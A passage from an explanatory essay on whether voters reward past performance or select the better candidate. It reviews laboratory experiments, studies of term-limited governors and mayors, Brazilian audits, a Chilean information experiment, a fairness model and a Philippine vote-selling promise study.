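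An example with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. Suppose policy A is right for voters 70 per cent of the time, and policy B is right the rest of the time. Half of politicians prefer A and half prefer B, whatever the circumstances, but nearly all would choose either policy to stay in office. No election follows the second term, so in that term a politician who prefers A will be right 70 per cent of the time, and one who prefers B only 30 per cent.

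An incumbent who chooses B when B is right has done what voters wanted. But a few politicians always follow their own taste, so his choice suggests that he prefers B, and a forward-looking voter replaces him. She keeps an incumbent who chose A when A was wrong, because that choice suggests that he prefers A.

Politicians who expect voters to try to select the better candidate always choose A, which is right 70 per cent of the time. If they expected voters to reward the right choice, nearly all of them would make it. In the second term, the winner is right about half the time in either case. Voters can therefore expect about 1.5 right decisions over the two terms if they reward good conduct, and about 1.2 if they try to select the better candidate.

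Woon's participants strongly tended to vote retrospectively, judging the incumbent by what he had already done, even though they hadn't promised to. Further experiments supported the explanation that they used this rule as a shortcut because it was hard to work out the incumbent's type and what it meant for the next term. The result shows that people will pass up a gain that is hard to see, but they might not do so when the gain is obvious.

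### When the gain is obvious

An experiment with 345 students at a large German university in 2016 made the gain obvious. Each group had an incumbent, a challenger and three voters. The incumbent divided 120 units of experimental money between himself and the voters in one of five ways. The voters then chose between him and the challenger, and the winner received 140 units.

In one version of the experiment, each voter got 20 after the election whoever won. In the other, each got 30 if the incumbent won and 20 if the challenger won. Voters in the second version knew the incumbent was worth 10 more to them, however badly he had treated them. A voter who cared only about money and thought her vote might decide the election should have voted for him.

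| What the incumbent did | Voter's own share | Votes for him without the bonus | Votes for him with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all 120 | 0 | 4% | 15% |
| Kept 60 and gave two voters 30 each | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Kept 60 and gave two voters 30 each | 30 | 40% | 51% |
| Kept nothing and gave two voters 60 each | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| Kept 30 and gave all three voters 30 each | 30 | 70% | 86% |

The bonus raised the incumbent's support by 10 to 16 percentage points in each of these cases, so voters did look ahead. But about 85 per cent still voted against an incumbent who had kept everything. Voters also considered more than their own share, since those who got 30 were much less likely to support him if he had kept 60 and left another voter with nothing. Incumbents seem to have expected this, since they gave away 88 on average with the bonus and 91 without it.

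Some voters may have punished greedy incumbents because they were sure that the other two voters would do the same, so they had nothing to lose by joining them. When incumbents kept everything, all three voters rejected them 75 per cent of the time. The experimenters asked voters whether they thought their vote was likely to be decisive. Those who did responded no more strongly to the bonus than the others, which counts against this explanation.

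The voters also had to decide how they would vote after every possible division before they learned the actual one, and a computer then applied their decisions. This is a little like committing to a rule, except that the incumbent couldn't see it. A voter who has already received the money might find it easier to forgive the incumbent.

The bonus favoured the incumbent, so the experiment tested whether voters would carry out a threat to remove someone they would do better to keep. The voter in the accounts example has instead promised to re-elect someone she would do better to replace. To test a promise like hers, the experimenters would have had to pay voters more for replacing an incumbent who had treated them well.

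### Promises, generous leaders and good intentions

Experiments on promises have mostly studied those made by candidates. In Feltovich and Giovannoni's *Selection vs. accountability* (2015), an official decided how much to take from a common fund, and voters learned the amount before choosing between him and a random challenger. In some versions, candidates could make non-binding promises about how much they would take. Those who promised to take less won more often, and voters punished officials who broke their promises. A forward-looking voter could also punish a broken promise, because an official who has broken one may well break another.

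Some laboratory evidence suggests that voters use elections to select good leaders. Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, let groups elect a leader who decided how much each member contributed to a common good. Leaders could have exploited the others, but elections led to full contributions. Hamman and his co-authors attribute this mainly to voters choosing public-spirited leaders and replacing any who fell short. In some groups, however, a bare majority free-rode on the contributions of the rest.

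Andrews and Bokemper (2025) found in *The Road to Reelection Is Paved with Good Intentions* that voters respond to an incumbent's intentions as well as to results. When groups competed, however, voters rewarded good intentions only in incumbents from their own group. A leader who has to take a sensible risk, like the one in Aghion and Jackson's model, might therefore be able to count on only his own group to forgive an honest failure.

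### Governors and mayors

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely tell why people voted as they did, but they can more easily check whether politicians behave differently when allowed to run again.

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, separated the effects of re-election incentives and competence using 14 American states that had limited governors to one term and, between 1965 and 1992, began to allow two. First-term governors who can run again have the same experience in the job as those who can't, so a difference in their performance should reflect the incentive. Governors in their second and last term have no more incentive than those limited to one term, but they have won re-election and learned on the job, so if they perform better, it should be because they are more competent.

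The table compares both groups with first-term governors who could not run again.

| Outcome | First-term governors who could run again | Second-term governors who could not |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
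| Economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last, for growth under second-term governors. The incentive and competence therefore seem to matter about equally. Alt and his co-authors can't tell how much of the competence comes from voters' choices and how much from experience.

They use the result to explain an earlier finding by the economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case. Governors who couldn't run again taxed and spent more, but the difference faded when Besley and Case added later years. By then, more of these governors were in a second term, so their greater competence may have made up for their weaker incentive.

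Many of the 14 states are in the South, and some may have changed their law because they liked the governor they had. Leaving out the governors in office when the law changed makes most of the estimates larger. Fowler (2024), in *Term Limits*, points out that whether lower taxes and spending are an improvement depends partly on a person's ideology, and considers growth and borrowing costs better measures.

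Fowler also describes a study by Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall that compares the same state legislators when they could and couldn't run again. When they couldn't run again, they sponsored fewer bills, got less done in committees and missed more votes. This comparison is cleaner in one respect, because a change in who holds the seat can't explain the difference.

In *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019) tried to measure the incentive and selection effects of elections in one model. They assumed that good governors always work hard and that bad ones do so only to win re-election. They then looked for the parameter values that best matched the approval ratings and re-election results of 93 American governors with a two-term limit.

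By their estimates, 52 per cent of governors are good, and the hope of re-election gets 27 per cent of the bad ones to work hard in their first term. This raises the share of all first-term governors who work hard by 13 percentage points. Voters also re-elect good governors more often, so 60 per cent of second-term governors are good. A two-term limit makes voters 4.2 per cent better off than a one-term limit does.

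Aruoba and his co-authors attribute about two-thirds of the gain in voters' welfare over a one-term limit to the re-election incentive and the rest to selection. Their published welfare figures are 360.3 with a one-term limit, 366.5 with selection alone and 375.3 with both. The incentive therefore accounts for 8.8 of the 15 points, which is closer to three-fifths.

Luck in elections weakens governors' incentive to work hard. Hard work raises their chance of re-election only from 45 to 72 per cent. If voters could see effort perfectly, 42 per cent of bad governors would work hard, and all of them would if elections also stopped depending on luck.

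The estimates depend on approval ratings being a good measure of performance. When Aruoba and colleagues used income growth instead, the estimated share of bad governors who responded to the incentive fell to 9 per cent, a figure they couldn't distinguish from zero.

Sieg and Yoon (2022), in *Electoral Accountability and Control in US Cities*, estimated a related model for mayors of large American cities with two-term limits. They also found that effort accounts for more of the total effect than selection does, although some types of mayor perform much better than others. By contrast, Stefano Gagliarducci and Tommaso Nannicini found that higher pay for Italian mayors improved performance mostly by attracting more capable politicians.

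Evidence that politicians respond to elections doesn't show that voters punish them even when doing so leaves the voters worse off. In the model that Alt and colleagues use to interpret their results, voters care only about the next term and re-elect governors with good results because they see those results as a sign of competence. Aruoba and colleagues also assume forward-looking voters, and in their model punishing laziness never conflicts with selecting good governors.

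The data on governors don't show which incumbents behaved well but faced a challenger who looked better, and they include no promises by voters to compare with later votes.

High re-election rates don't show that voters are keeping promises either. Fowler estimates that 64 per cent of incumbents' success in American elections comes from belonging to the party that local voters prefer, 12 per cent from their other personal qualities, and the remaining 24 per cent from the advantages of holding office.

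### What voters do with bad news

Audits in Brazil come closer to the accounts example, because voters learned something about the incumbent shortly before they voted. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery and published reports on how they had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2008 that these reports significantly affected mayors' election results, according to a review by Levine and colleagues.

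In a second study, from 2011, Ferraz and Finan found less corruption among mayors who could run again than among those who couldn't. Corrupt mayors might be more or less likely to win re-election, which would distort this comparison, so Ferraz and Finan also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election. Aruoba and colleagues caution that winners probably work harder than other mayors, so the effect of being able to run again may be different for winners than for mayors overall.

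Voters who read that their mayor has stolen money have reason both to punish him and to expect more theft, so their reaction can't show which reason they acted on. A better test would be to tell voters that the mayor had done everything they asked but was likely to do badly in a second term.

Levine and colleagues describe a 2019 study in Brazil by Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo, in which voters punished corrupt mayors in hypothetical choices but not in real elections. Local concerns such as jobs and health care, and attitudes towards political dynasties, mattered more in practice. Accusations of corruption in real campaigns also tend to be vague.

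Voters who keep a corrupt mayor because he has brought jobs may be repaying him, or they may expect him to bring more. The gap is also a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how they would treat a hypothetical incumbent. The German students at least had real money at stake, though much less than voters have in an election.

VoxDev reports on an experiment in Chile in which researchers sent letters about local school results to more than 128,000 voters in 59 large municipalities where the mayor was running for re-election. News that a municipality was doing badly compared with others lowered turnout, and voters punished mayors who were performing poorly. Someone who stays at home withdraws support from the mayor without having to believe that a particular challenger would be better. This looks more like sanctioning than selection, but it could also mean that voters expected little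 from either candidate.

### Can a habit stand in for a promise?

Woon's finding suggests how voters might avoid the problem Fearon describes. A voter who re-elects whoever served her well, without working out what the next term will bring, never notices that she could gain by breaking her promise. Politicians who know this have a reason to serve her well. Her habit then works as an unintended commitment, and she may do better than a voter who looks ahead.

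The voter would do better to follow the habit in a random quarter of elections than in all of them. As with the lottery in the accounts example, a quarter would be enough to make bad incumbents open the books.

But an electorate may not behave like this single voter. Suppose that 40 per cent of voters always follow the habit and the rest always look ahead. The forward-looking majority then decides every election, so a bad incumbent who opens the books is certain to lose, even though many voters follow the habit. He therefore keeps the books shut, and the average falls back to 3.

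The habit of voting retrospectively may also be weakest when the voter most needs it. If people vote this way because it is hard to judge what an incumbent will do next, they should do so less when published accounts make it plain that the incumbent is bad. In the German experiment, an obvious gain of 10 changed only a minority of votes, which gives some reason to doubt that the habit would disappear altogether. But those voters were angry at someone who had taken their money, and people may be more willing to give up a gain for revenge than for gratitude.

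A habit of retrospective voting is also harder to tie to a particular act than a promise is. The voter in the accounts example wants to reward the incumbent for opening the books, but retrospective voters judge by how things have gone. Aruoba and colleagues mention evidence that events outside a governor's control can sway some votes if they happen just before an election. A good or bad year might therefore decide the election whether or not the incumbent opened the books.

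A taste for fairness could be sturdier than a shortcut, because a voter who likes to reward good conduct will still want to do so after she has worked out what it costs her. Blumenthal and Nunnari build this into a model in which nobody knows the incumbent's ability, and results depend on ability, effort and luck. The voter re-elects him if his expected ability is at least

the challenger's expected ability − η(*a* − *f*)*B*.

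Here *a* is the incumbent's effort, or what the voter believes it to be, *f* is the effort she considers fair, *B* is the value of office to him, and η is the weight she puts on treating him as he deserves. If *a* exceeds *f*, she will keep him even when he seems somewhat less able than the challenger.

Without this taste, the incumbent works only if his effort is hidden, because he hopes that voters will mistake its results for ability. Once voters can see his effort, he stops. With it, visible effort can win him votes directly. Suppose that ability and luck both have a standard deviation of 1, office is worth 1, effort *a* lowers the incumbent's payoff by *a*²/2, and the voter considers an effort of 0.25 fair. The model then gives these results:

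| Weight on fairness, η | Effort when the voter can't see it | Effort when she can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

In this example, the incumbent exerts more effort when the voter can see it, if η is above 0.5. In the bottom row, the voter keeps an incumbent whose expected ability is up to 0.27 below the challenger's. She accepts a worse second term to reward the first, as she would to keep a promise, but here she wants to give the reward.

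The incumbent's effort also depends on what the voter considers fair. If she raises her standard from 0.25 to 0.5, his visible effort rises slightly, from 0.52 to 0.56. If she raises it to 1.5, he has almost no hope of satisfying her, and his effort drops to 0.07. Blumenthal and Nunnari warn that if voters respond to lazy politicians by raising their standards, effort may fall further.

The closest evidence on promises by voters comes from the Philippines, where politicians often pay for votes. In a field experiment, Dean Yang and his co-authors invited voters to promise not to sell their votes. Most agreed, and the invitation reduced vote-selling by 10.9 percentage points in the election with the smallest stakes. It had less effect in races where the payments were larger. Inviting voters to promise to vote their conscience even if they took money was significantly less effective.

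Yang and his co-authors explain this with a model in which people know they will be tempted and also dislike breaking their word, so making a promise helps them resist. Unlike the voter in the accounts example, these people are tempted because what they want changes when somebody offers them money.

The voters in the Philippines only had to restrain themselves, so it didn't matter whether politicians believed them. But a promise of re-election can persuade bad incumbents to disclose the government's records only if they believe that a majority will still re-elect them as promised after reading those records.
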